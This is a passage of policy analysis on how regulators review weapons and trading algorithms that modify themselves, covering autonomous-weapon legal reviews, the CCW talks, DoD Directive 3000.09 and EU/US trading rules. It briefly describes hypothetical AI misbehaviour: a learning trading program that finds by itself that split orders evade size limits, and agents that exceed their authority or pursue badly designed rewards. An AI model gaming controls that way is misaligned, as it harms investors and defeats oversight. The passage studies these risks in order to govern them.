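The third premise is hard to dispute for a weapon on an ordinary battlefield. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether there is smoke or whether a vehicle is moving, produce more than a million combinations, even before counting any changes the weapon makes to itself.

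McFarland and Assaad would not require another review when a weapon learns to pursue a fixed goal more effectively, provided the change does not increase the risk of unlawful harm. A gun could learn how far ahead of a moving target to aim, but not to fire at targets closer to civilians than its reviewers had assumed, even if this destroyed more targets. A change in the kind or degree of risk to civilians would require a human review.

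Suppose a gun can change its aiming correction by at most 0.1 mil a day, and reviewers have approved a total change of 2 mils. The gun could reach that limit in 20 days, so the next review is due by then. A change of 2 mils moves a shell's point of impact by about 20 metres at a range of 10 kilometres, so the reviewers should also have considered whether an error of that size would endanger nearby civilians.

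Target recognition is much harder to limit in this way. A small change to a neural network's parameters can make it classify a bus as a tank, so limiting how much the parameters change does not reliably limit what the weapon attacks. Engineers could stop the weapon from adding categories to its target list, but it could still start putting buses in a category already on the list. McFarland and Assaad's argument therefore seems to allow some learning in aiming but very little in recognition, even though learning is most needed in recognition because enemies change their camouflage.

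Lawyers would also need access to weapons during a war. If 200 drones learned separately, each could need its own review. The drones could instead share one learned version, which would need only one review, but then a mistake would affect all 200. Researchers are working on systems that report their own changes and flag when they may need a review. These reports would save time, but their reliability would need independent testing.

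### Tyres on tanks

At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and technical experts discussed a scenario in which autonomous weapons stopped recognising an enemy's tanks after the enemy put tyres on them. Two US Army officers describe the scenario in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* and write that armies may need to update such weapons within hours rather than weeks or months.

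If the weapon starts missing tanks, a new review is probably not due under the US Army's rule, because nobody has modified the weapon. The Army requires a review when soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, which invalidates the original legal opinion. Missing a tank does not in itself endanger civilians, but a commander should still check whether the tyres cause other mistakes and whether the weapon still meets the conditions of its approval.

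**Soldiers lower the recogniser's cut-off.** Suppose the weapon attacks only objects that score at least 80% as tanks, and tanks with tyres score 65%. Lowering the cut-off to 60% would let the weapon detect those tanks again within minutes. But the weapon could then also attack civilian lorries that score between 60% and 80%. This changes the weapon's anticipated effects, so a new review would be due.

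Engineers retrain the recogniser with added images of tanks with tyres and install the new version. The intended use is still to attack tanks, so the need for a review depends on whether the anticipated effects have changed. The recogniser may now treat tyres as a sign of a tank, which would endanger a lorry carrying tyres. Engineers therefore need to test the update before a lawyer can judge whether it is substantial. The officers do not set a threshold, but they urge the Army to decide when retraining on new enemy tactics requires a review.

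A useful test would include tractors, lorries loaded with tyres and the vehicles from earlier tests. Showing that the recogniser mistakes fewer than 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank would again require testing it on about 3,000 independent images without a mistake. A computer could process these in minutes, but people would have to collect and label them first.

**Someone has to carry out the legal review.** The National Security Law Division, an office of the Army's senior lawyers, normally does this on behalf of the Judge Advocate General. The Lieber Institute article calls this centralised process a "single point of failure" that cannot keep pace with changes at the front. It proposes three alternatives:

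- Lawyers in military units could carry out preliminary reviews, with final approval from higher up. This would speed up the early work, but the weapon might still have to wait for approval. In a major operation, the Army could delegate more of the approvals to lower levels.
- The central office could approve the basic system, and lawyers at the headquarters responsible for the region could review modifications. They are more likely to finish within hours, provided engineers can test the update that quickly.
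- The central office could create a fast-track board and use AI to help decide which cases were most urgent. This would help with a few urgent updates, but less if every unit needed one at once.

One risk of moving reviews closer to the front, according to Buchan, is that commanders and their legal advisers may lack the technical knowledge to assess AI and may be unable to reach the experts who have it. They may also lack expertise in other relevant areas, such as human rights law. A combination of central and regional review seems best. The central office could decide in advance which updates are allowed and which tests they must pass, and regional lawyers could check the results. This would resemble the FDA's advance approval of changes to medical devices.

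The enemy might respond again, for example by removing the tyres from its tanks and leaving tyres on abandoned buses. Testers should then compare each further update with the last version that lawyers reviewed, not just with the previous version.

If the weapon updated itself, there would be no pause in which anyone could decide whether a review was due. Reviewers would have to approve the learning beforehand and show that it would not make the weapon attack buses or lorries. This would be especially hard because the enemy could choose what the weapon learned from.

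The scenario doesn't show that an army has fielded such a weapon. The officers cite the rapid exchange of tactics in Ukraine as evidence that armies will need faster reviews. Updating a weapon within hours has a tactical advantage, but for now it is less clear how to review the update that quickly.

### When reviewers can't understand the weapon

Faster reviews don't help if reviewers can't get the evidence they need. Buchan notes that developers often cannot explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Without a technical explanation, a weapon's success in distinguishing soldiers from civilians during tests may be "more luck than judgement".

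Engineers may reasonably object that armies use other things they can't fully explain, including human judgement. A large, realistic test is useful evidence even without an explanation. But an explanation matters more once a weapon changes, because it helps reviewers predict whether the change will affect safety.

If experts can't satisfy the reviewers, Buchan suggests using the weapon only for defence, in predictable environments or under direct human control. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, the state may have to keep it out of combat. Keeping a learning weapon in predictable environments would reduce how much it could encounter, but would also remove some of the reason for using one.

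### Who answers for what a weapon has learned?

Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People normally answer for a machine if they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that changes its own rules may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame either of them.

Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to autonomous weapons. Suppose a weapon, for reasons its programmers did not give it, attacks soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers can say its behaviour went beyond their design, and the commander can say he did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each killing, so he concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

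The main reply is that the commander still chose to release the weapon. A commander may know that a weapon is unpredictable without being able to predict a particular mistake. The self-updating recogniser in the earlier example had an 11% chance of having become dangerous after six months. A commander who knew this could not reasonably call a bad strike unforeseeable, even without knowing which drone would make the mistake.

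This reply is convincing when the commander knew, or should have known, about the risk. It is weaker if competent reviewers approved the weapon and it then changed without warning. In that case, the officials who allowed unreviewed changes and the engineers who supplied misleading test results may bear more of the responsibility. Each person's share can be hard to determine, especially if nobody recorded the changes.

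Moral responsibility also differs from criminal guilt. A prosecutor usually has to prove what the accused knew or intended, which is also a problem when trading algorithms learn to manipulate markets. A state can be legally responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Compensation from the state would help the victims, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who, like Sparrow, thinks a person must answer for each death.

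The gap therefore seems real for some individual crimes, but narrower than originally argued. Armies can reduce it by assigning someone to approve each range of permitted changes and by telling commanders when a weapon changes.

### What the draft international rules cover

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its expert group prepared the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025. (The initials stand for the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems.) Several provisions affect weapons that learn:

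| Draft provision | Wording | Possible effect on a learning weapon |
|---|---|---|
| States may not use a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires | Prohibition | Would rule out a weapon whose learning made its effects too unpredictable |
| The weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning" | States "should" ensure this | Would restrict some learning during a mission |
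| States review modifications that significantly affect targeting or the weapon's anticipated effects | States "should" ensure this | Could cover both retraining and changes the weapon makes itself |
| States and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about the weapon | Statement of responsibility | Would prevent them from transferring responsibility to the machine |

The provision on real-time learning comes closest to a direct rule on self-modifying weapons, but the draft doesn't define "mission parameters". They probably include the types of target, the area and the length of the mission. A drone that added buses to its target list would plainly have changed a parameter. But if the list stayed the same and the drone learned to classify buses as tanks, a state could argue that the parameters hadn't changed. The provision on reviewing modifications would cover this case better,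 because the weapon's targeting would have changed significantly.

After the draft, the 128 countries in the Convention agreed on a final set of elements on 4 September 2026, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported two days later that the text was not yet public.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, gives some idea of the result. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the final elements required human judgement and control, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects. He did not mention learning during use. Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had brought last-minute changes and that important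 paragraphs had been deleted. The December provisions therefore show what countries were considering, but not whether they agreed to restrict real-time learning.

Even the agreed wording may not create new duties. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood the references to human judgement and control as adding nothing to existing law. It also said these references should not require constant direct control over a weapon, and that the text should not become the basis for a binding agreement.

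### The November 2026 conference

The Convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the expert group's work. According to Anews, the countries gave the group a mandate to continue developing an international agreement in 2027 and 2028. The group is to recommend the agreement's legal form in 2028, so the result could be a binding protocol or something weaker.

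Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the countries agreed to "develop" an instrument. But ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) describes the outcome as formal negotiations. The countries have not promised to produce a treaty.

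The United States and Russia opposed a commitment to binding rules, and ABC Color also names Israel among the main opponents. At the September meeting, Russia had said that existing humanitarian law already applied fully and that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions. It supported human control but wanted each state to decide its form. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed tougher limits by drawing out the talks.

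Existing law already prohibits attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, whatever technology an army uses. But each country judges its own weapons, usually in secret, and countries differ on how much a weapon must change before they review it again. A treaty could set a common threshold, though countries would still have to agree on how to check compliance.

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, and during the conference it counted more than 95 that supported a treaty. LB.ua reports over 100. This support was not enough because the Convention works by consensus.

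The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants a binding treaty. Before the final expert meeting, the ICRC (2026) asked countries to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. It also wanted to limit other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house that soldiers were using as a base would not qualify, even if humanitarian law allowed them to be attacked there. After the conference, according to Anews, the ICRC also called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

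That ban would matter most for weapons that learn in use, but its effect would depend on how countries defined "unpredictable". A gun that could adjust its aim only within a tested range might remain lawful, but a target-recognition system that could learn to attack a different kind of vehicle probably would not. The ban could also cover a weapon whose software is locked if its behaviour became unpredictable in a new environment. Cordula Droege of the Red Cross says in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* that the organisation does not want to ban all autonomous weapons.

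A new treaty could also affect weapons already in service. Buchan argues that a state must review its weapons again when its international obligations change, even if the weapons have not changed.

Supporters could try to negotiate a treaty through the UN General Assembly, where a single country cannot block a decision. In October 2026, 163 states in one of the Assembly's committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. A treaty made this way would not need American or Russian approval, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.

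## United States rules for retesting and re-approving changed weapons

The Pentagon's main rules for changed autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The United States carries out legal reviews of weapons even though it is not bound by Article 36, and the directive adds requirements for testing and for approval by senior officials.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September. By 4 December there was no public sign of a new version. The Pentagon published the 2012 and 2023 versions, but it could have revised the directive without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The 2023 version is the latest public one and presumably still applies.

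### A retrained drone under the 2023 directive

Suppose the weapon in the tyres-on-tanks scenario is a US Army drone that attacks tanks in a marked area without a person approving each attack, and engineers have retrained the software it uses to recognise tanks.

Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), three senior officials had to approve the drone before formal development began, and three had to approve it again before it entered service. Both groups included the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the second approval, the officials had to verify that lawyers had reviewed the drone and that somebody would monitor changes in its surroundings, its data and how soldiers used it.

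After the drone's initial operational tests, its owners must keep collecting data as the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs. These data might reveal the problem with the tyres, but probably only if somebody checks the raw images for tanks the drone missed.

Once engineers have retrained the recogniser, they must test whether "critical safety features" have got worse. The directive doesn't define the term. A command that aborts an attack surely counts, but the recogniser's ability to rule out a bus as a target may not. A separate clause covers most of this gap. It requires the drone's owners to watch for changes that call for more testing to show that the drone will still avoid unintended attacks.

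The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required a regression test after any change, whereas the 2023 version calls for the "best-available" methods. The looser rule is reasonable given the limits of regression tests, but it leaves more to the testers' judgement.

The tests must also identify any new **operating state**, which the directive defines as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". On the simplest reading, the drone has four states. A state transition matrix records which state can follow which:

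| From | Searching | Tracking | Attacking | Returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tracking | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attacking | No | Yes | – | Yes |
| Returning | No | No | No | – |

If an update let the drone go straight from searching to attacking, a "No" in the top row would become a "Yes", and the Director could order new operational tests of the whole drone. If the update added a fifth state, such as following another drone, the Director could order tests of how the drone behaves in that state.

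Retraining the recogniser does not change this table. The drone still moves from tracking to attacking when it recognises a tank, but different objects, perhaps including a bus, may now trigger that move. This narrow reading therefore misses the most dangerous kind of learned change. On a broader reading, the "vector" could include every parameter in the recogniser. Each update would then create a new operating state, and a drone that learned in flight would pass through thousands of them, which would require more testing than anyone could do.

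Finally, the directive requires a **new senior review** if the drone "substantially" differs from the approved version in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, and the difference takes it outside the earlier approval. The retrained drone has the same mission and targets, but tyres are a new countermeasure. The update is probably within the original approval if officials approved the drone for use against camouflaged tanks in general, but it may not be if they considered only nets and paint. When a new review is due, the drone needs both approvals again.

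The service that owns the drone makes the first judgement about whether the change is substantial. It can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice but does not have to. The directive calls for a written record when a service decides that a weapon is exempt from senior review, but not when it decides that a change is too small to need that review.

### Exemptions and the urgent-need waiver

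The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example with a laser. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems.

Some weapons that the directive does cover need no senior review, though they still need testing after a change:

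- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.
- Weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against incoming objects such as missiles, while an operator supervises and can stop them.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The 2012 version gave some forms of electronic attack as an example.

The last exemption matters because a jammer is more likely than most weapons to modify itself, yet it could change its methods completely without going back to the senior officials.

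A learned change could also undermine the reason for an exemption. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if soldiers fire them so that the missile is likely to detect only the target the soldiers selected. If an update enabled the missile to recognise more kinds of vehicle, it might detect other targets in the same area. It would still count as semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on how people intend the weapon to work.

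The directive may not apply at all to software that picks out targets for a commander if the Pentagon does not class that software as part of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The directive's tests would then apply when developers retrained it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants updated definitions, but not a complete rewrite.

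In urgent cases, any one of four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. A waiver removes the requirement for officials outside the drone's own programme to check that testing and legal review have been done, but both are still required. The 2012 version stated that a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 version omits this, but it separately requires the services to carry out legal reviews, and a waiver does not cover that requirement.

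### Quick changes and slow tests

The directive also requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms "on new input data". Before the weapon enters service, officials must verify that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. This is partly a safety measure, since the Army would want a correction within days if the drone started attacking lorries.

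But the correction is another change, so it needs testing too, and faster testing would save much more time than faster retraining. Suppose engineers retrain the drone in an hour and then run the 50-hour test described earlier, with about 3,000 one-minute trials. Cutting the retraining to ten minutes would shorten the total wait by less than 2%, while running ten trials at once would shorten it to about six hours.

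While the tests are running, a commander can keep using the faulty version, try the untested correction or switch the weapon off. The directive favours switching it off, since operators must have clear procedures for doing so. The Pentagon's AI principles also call for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Switching the weapon off is usually acceptable for a drone that hunts tanks, but not for a gun that protects a base from missiles.

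When people make the change, they can meet both requirements by finishing the tests before installing the new version. A weapon that learns in flight starts using the change at once, before anyone can test it. The directive says that changes "will undergo" appropriate testing but not that the testing must come first, and it has no provision specifically for weapons that reprogram themselves.

### Does every retraining need a new approval?

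Gregory Allen raised this question in 2022, before the Pentagon revised its 2012 autonomous weapons policy. In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, he wrote that nobody in the Pentagon had yet tried to get a weapon through the senior review, which had 11 requirements. If every retraining required another review, approval could become impossible to get.

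Allen suggested that the senior officials approve the process of updating a weapon. The officials would examine how developers produce new training data and test each update, and list the new features that require another review. He compared this to how the car industry handles software updates. It also resembles the FDA's advance approval of changes to medical devices. The idea suits retraining, because people carry out each step and can hold back a bad version. It works much less well for a weapon that learns in use, because the same process would have to run without people.

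The 2023 revision partly addressed Allen's question about retraining. Its new "substantially differ" clause implies that routine retraining needs no new senior review if the weapon stays within its earlier approval. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the revision was "not a major policy change" and was meant to clarify the language. The Pentagon does not seem to have answered the question more directly, and the directive gives no measure of what counts as substantial.

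Whether a continuously changing weapon needs new approval depends on what "algorithm" means. If the algorithm is the trained recogniser, every update changes it slightly, and at some point the difference becomes substantial. If it is the learning procedure, the drone could learn to attack buses while the approved algorithm stayed the same. The first reading fits the purpose of the review much better, but the text doesn't rule out the second.

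The clause at least uses the version of the weapon that officials approved as the baseline, rather than the most recent one. But someone has to keep measuring the total difference from that baseline, and the directive doesn't specify how often.

This might not happen reliably. GAO, the congressional audit office, surveyed officials responsible for ten military AI projects, including weapons. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials for three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common the problem is. The survey also concerned a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not Directive 3000.09. But the Pentagon division that helps staff apply that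 memo had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, which makes rapid improvement unlikely.

### What the 2026 measures add

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the update and requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. The memorandum tells national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also tells them to make sure no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

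This would stop a supplier from quietly replacing the language model behind a military planning tool, for example. The rule is less clear for a weapon that modifies itself. A supplier could argue that by buying a learning weapon, the government approved every later change. The memorandum doesn't define "material modification", so the contract would have to.

NSPM-11 also gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI, including methods for systems already in service. The methods go to White House officials before any publication, and some may be classified. If the methods specify how to retest a model after an update, they could settle much of what the directive leaves open.

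A second measure, guidance called "Accelerated Mission Software", covers software that AI helps to write. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the Pentagon's chief information officer signed it on 31 August and it took effect on 8 September. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat code from an AI as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security. Developers must also record the models, versions and important datasets they used.

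Of the three measures, this comes closest to a ban on unreviewed changes, but whether it applies depends on how the weapon changes. If a drone's software agent rewrote the code that decides when to abort an attack, the rule would plausibly require a person to approve the new code first. If the drone adjusted the numerical parameters in its recogniser, the rule might not apply, because no AI would have written any code. Parameter changes are more likely in a weapon and harder for a reviewer to understand.

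The third measure applies only to weapons and other equipment for stopping drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September to speed up approval of this equipment. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), he issued a correction in November. It is unclear what he corrected. The terms below come from accounts of the memo as first announced, so some may have changed.

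The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to a Pentagon statement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need.

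The rule on safety reviews avoids duplicate work when a system is locked. If the system learns, however, finding out whether a change has created a new risk requires testing, which is much of what a safety review is for. The services could avoid this problem by treating every lasting change to the software as a new configuration, but then a system that changed daily would never qualify for the exemption.

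The ten-day limit puts pressure on lawyers but not engineers, because the ten days begin only when the test results arrive. Ten days is still longer than the few hours that some Army officers want. If a jammer updated itself every week, the lawyers could finish reviewing one version after the next was already in use.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that approval in one part of the armed forces should speed up approval in another. This is risky if two units have jammers that learned separately, since test results for one may not apply to the other. But the memo also allows temporary approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. These could suit a learning system well, because an approval that expired after, say, 30 days would force someone to look at the system again even if no one had noticed a change.

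### Gallego's concerns and the case for speed

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed NSPM-11. He feared that a hurried update would weaken testing and lead to attacks on civilians or on American and allied troops. An ally that suffered such an accident might close its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy would then have a reason to cause one by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. His questions included how the Pentagon was guarding against this and whether the group developing its autonomous weapons had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

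The letter does not discuss weapons that learn in use, but the argument about manipulation applies especially well to them, because an enemy could also corrupt what they learn. Gallego is less convincing in treating the 90-day deadline itself as a danger, since a short deadline doesn't determine what the new text will say.

The administration argues that caution carries risks too. NSPM-11 blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors fielded autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It also says that AI can make attacks more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. In his counter-drone memo, Hegseth asks commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a new system. This is reasonable when drones are already attacking a base, because people can die from waiting for a perfect defence as well as from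 using a faulty one.

The leaders of Project Agincourt, the effort to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, wrote in an October letter that competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which systems the Pentagon expands. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the letter, which gives their aim as "a system built to adapt at scale". Realistic exercises are better evidence than paperwork, but combat results come too late to prevent a wrongful attack and may be from an older version of the weapon.

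Some of the delay may come from people misunderstanding the policy. Allen quotes an Army colonel who said in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a person to authorise every engagement, which it did not. A former official whose office rewrote the directive describes in War on the Rocks a widespread belief inside the Pentagon that autonomous weapons were prohibited. If such misunderstanding causes much of the delay, a clearer directive could reduce it without weakening any test. It would not help with a recogniser that has to be retrained every week, because the testing itself takes time.

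### Proposals in Congress

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, and the deputy secretary can waive part of it. Congress could make the rules harder to change by putting them into law. It usually passes such laws through the annual defence policy bill, which *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes as one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year. The bill for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI. One created a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to work on AI policy, including how to evaluate AI.

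For the next bill, a Senate committee has approved rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* attributes the Senate's interest partly to concern about the administration's changes to AI policy. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 5 June, the day Trump signed NSPM-11. The House version would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would let the Pentagon decide more of the details.

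As of July 2026, it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would be included in the final law. Under the House bill, the Pentagon would still decide what counts as a substantial change and could revise that definition at each annual review. A threshold written into law would be more stable, but Congress might find it hard to choose one that suited both an aiming correction and a target recogniser, and it would have to pass another law to correct a bad choice.

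## Supervising trading algorithms that change

Trading firms change their algorithms much more often than armies change their weapons, and the European Union has detailed rules on what a firm must do when it changes one. Most of these rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The United Kingdom kept a nearly identical version after leaving the EU and amended it in October 2025. In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, explains how national supervisors should apply the EU version.

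### One algorithm under the European rules

Suppose a firm's program forecasts share prices and sends its own orders to an exchange. Every night it adjusts the weights in its forecasting model to fit the day's results, and the next morning it trades using the new weights.

The rules cover this program because it decides at least one feature of an order, such as its price, size or timing. They would still cover it if a trader had to approve each order. They don't cover a tool that only points out an opportunity and leaves the trader to decide on and enter the order, however often the tool changes itself.

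Before the firm first uses the program, it must test outside the live trading system that the program doesn't behave in unintended ways and keeps working when the market is under stress. The firm also checks that orders and data pass correctly between the program and the exchange. A person chosen by senior management then authorises the release. The firm must set limits in advance on how many securities the program trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds and the number of trading venues it uses.

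Once the program is trading, automatic controls check every order before it reaches the exchange. They block orders that are too large or outside a set price range. They also disable the program after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which only warn. It also wants size limits to apply to a whole order as well as to the pieces an algorithm cuts it into. Otherwise, an order for 90,000 shares could pass a limit of 10,000 as ten pieces of 9,000. A learning program rewarded for completing large orders could discover by itself that small pieces get through.

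The trader in charge and independent risk-control staff must both monitor the program in real time. The firm needs a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. It must also run surveillance software that looks for market manipulation and can be adapted to changes in the firm's trading strategy. If the program has changed the strategy by itself, the surveillance staff may not know that the software needs adapting.

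Once a year, the firm assesses its algorithms and controls, tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months, and writes a validation report. By the time the firm writes the report, the program will have traded with about 250 different sets of weights, most of which will no longer be in use.

### When a nightly revision becomes a substantial update

The regulation requires a new authorisation before any "substantial update", but the provisions on testing don't define the term. ESMA applies it to any modification that "may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of an algorithm, and lists changes after which retesting would be good practice. The table applies that list to changes a program might make overnight.

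| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A new estimate of how volatile a share has been | Probably not an update, since the program is following the procedure the firm tested |
| New weights in the forecasting model | Retraining, so the firm should consider retesting, but a small recalibration might not count |
| A new condition for buying a share | An update to the decision rules |
| New shares or exchanges | An update to the program's scope |
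| New order limits or kill-switch settings | An update to the risk controls |

It is hard to tell whether revising the weights counts as a material change. Read literally, ESMA's definition covers every nightly revision, because each one is meant to alter the program's forecasts. But ESMA also warns that small recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody has tested, which implies that some recalibrations are not material on their own.

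The most workable reading is that a revision becomes a substantial update when the program's behaviour differs materially from that of the version the firm last tested. The firm would have to decide how large a difference is material. It could replay the same recorded trading days through both versions and count the orders that differ. Suppose the tested version sends 10,000 orders, and the firm retests once 300 of them have changed. If each nightly revision changes 50 orders, a new test could be due after six nights. Like a parallel trial, though, a replay wouldn't show how other traders would react to the new orders.

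A cautious firm could treat every revision as a substantial update. Software would test the new weights overnight, and the designated person would authorise them before the market opened. This is feasible, but it replaces self-modification with retraining, and automation bias could weaken the daily check. If a program learned after every trade, nobody could authorise each change in time. The firm could run it only after testing the whole range within which the weights might move, much as the FDA approves some changes to medical devices in advance.

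Two other provisions assume that a person makes each change. A person designated by senior management must review any "proposed material change" to the live system before it takes effect, so an unreviewed material change breaks the rule. The firm must also record who made and who approved each material change. When an algorithm revises itself, the firm could name the engineer who wrote the update procedure, but that engineer may never have seen the new weights.

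The EU's AI Act currently adds little to these requirements. ESMA notes that the Act does not list AI-based algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, although the list comes up for review every year.

### The same algorithm in the United States

A US broker running this program would have to follow the market-access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires controls that reject orders above pre-set credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must keep the financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, even when the orders come from a customer's algorithm. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

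The rule does not mention retesting an algorithm that has changed. The nightly revision would therefore not trigger any specific step, although the broker would still have to make sure its controls suited the program's new behavior. An order limit has the advantage of working the same way whatever the program has learned, but a program can change a great deal without exceeding any limit.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, fills part of the gap with guidance. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015) suggests that firms track and approve material changes to trading code, test them away from the live system, try new strategies on a small scale first and keep old versions of the code. In this example, however, the code is the same every night and only the weights change. A firm that archived only the code would have 250 identical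 copies and could not recreate the version that traded on a given day.

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) addresses the problem more directly, suggesting that firms using generative AI record which model version they used and when. It also warns that an agent may act without human approval, exceed its authority or harm investors by pursuing a badly designed reward. FINRA found that member firms mostly used generative AI to summarise documents, so this advice is largely about future trading agents. FINRA intends its rules to apply in the same way whatever technology a firm uses.

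If the program belonged to a large bank, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) would also be relevant. The Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued it jointly on 17 April, replacing guidance from 2011. It says that models are generally validated before their first use, and that later validation should depend partly on how often and how much the model changes. In an urgent case, a bank can start using a model before validation is complete if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. A model that changes nightly would need more frequent checks than one that changes every two years, but the guidance sets no interval.

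The new guidance covers conventional forecasting models, including those that use machine learning, but excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". It could therefore cover a one-weight forecaster if the bank used it as part of a complex model, but would exclude an agent like EvolveTrade, which rewrites its own instructions. The guidance isn't enforceable, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

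Two American Banker articles disagree about how much the exclusion matters. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers will have to sort out the problems of AI agents themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* replies that regulators left agents out because no fixed framework could keep up with them, not because agents need no governance. The guidance supports the second view, since it tells banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for excluded tools, but it leaves each bank to judge how much control is enough. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

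### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

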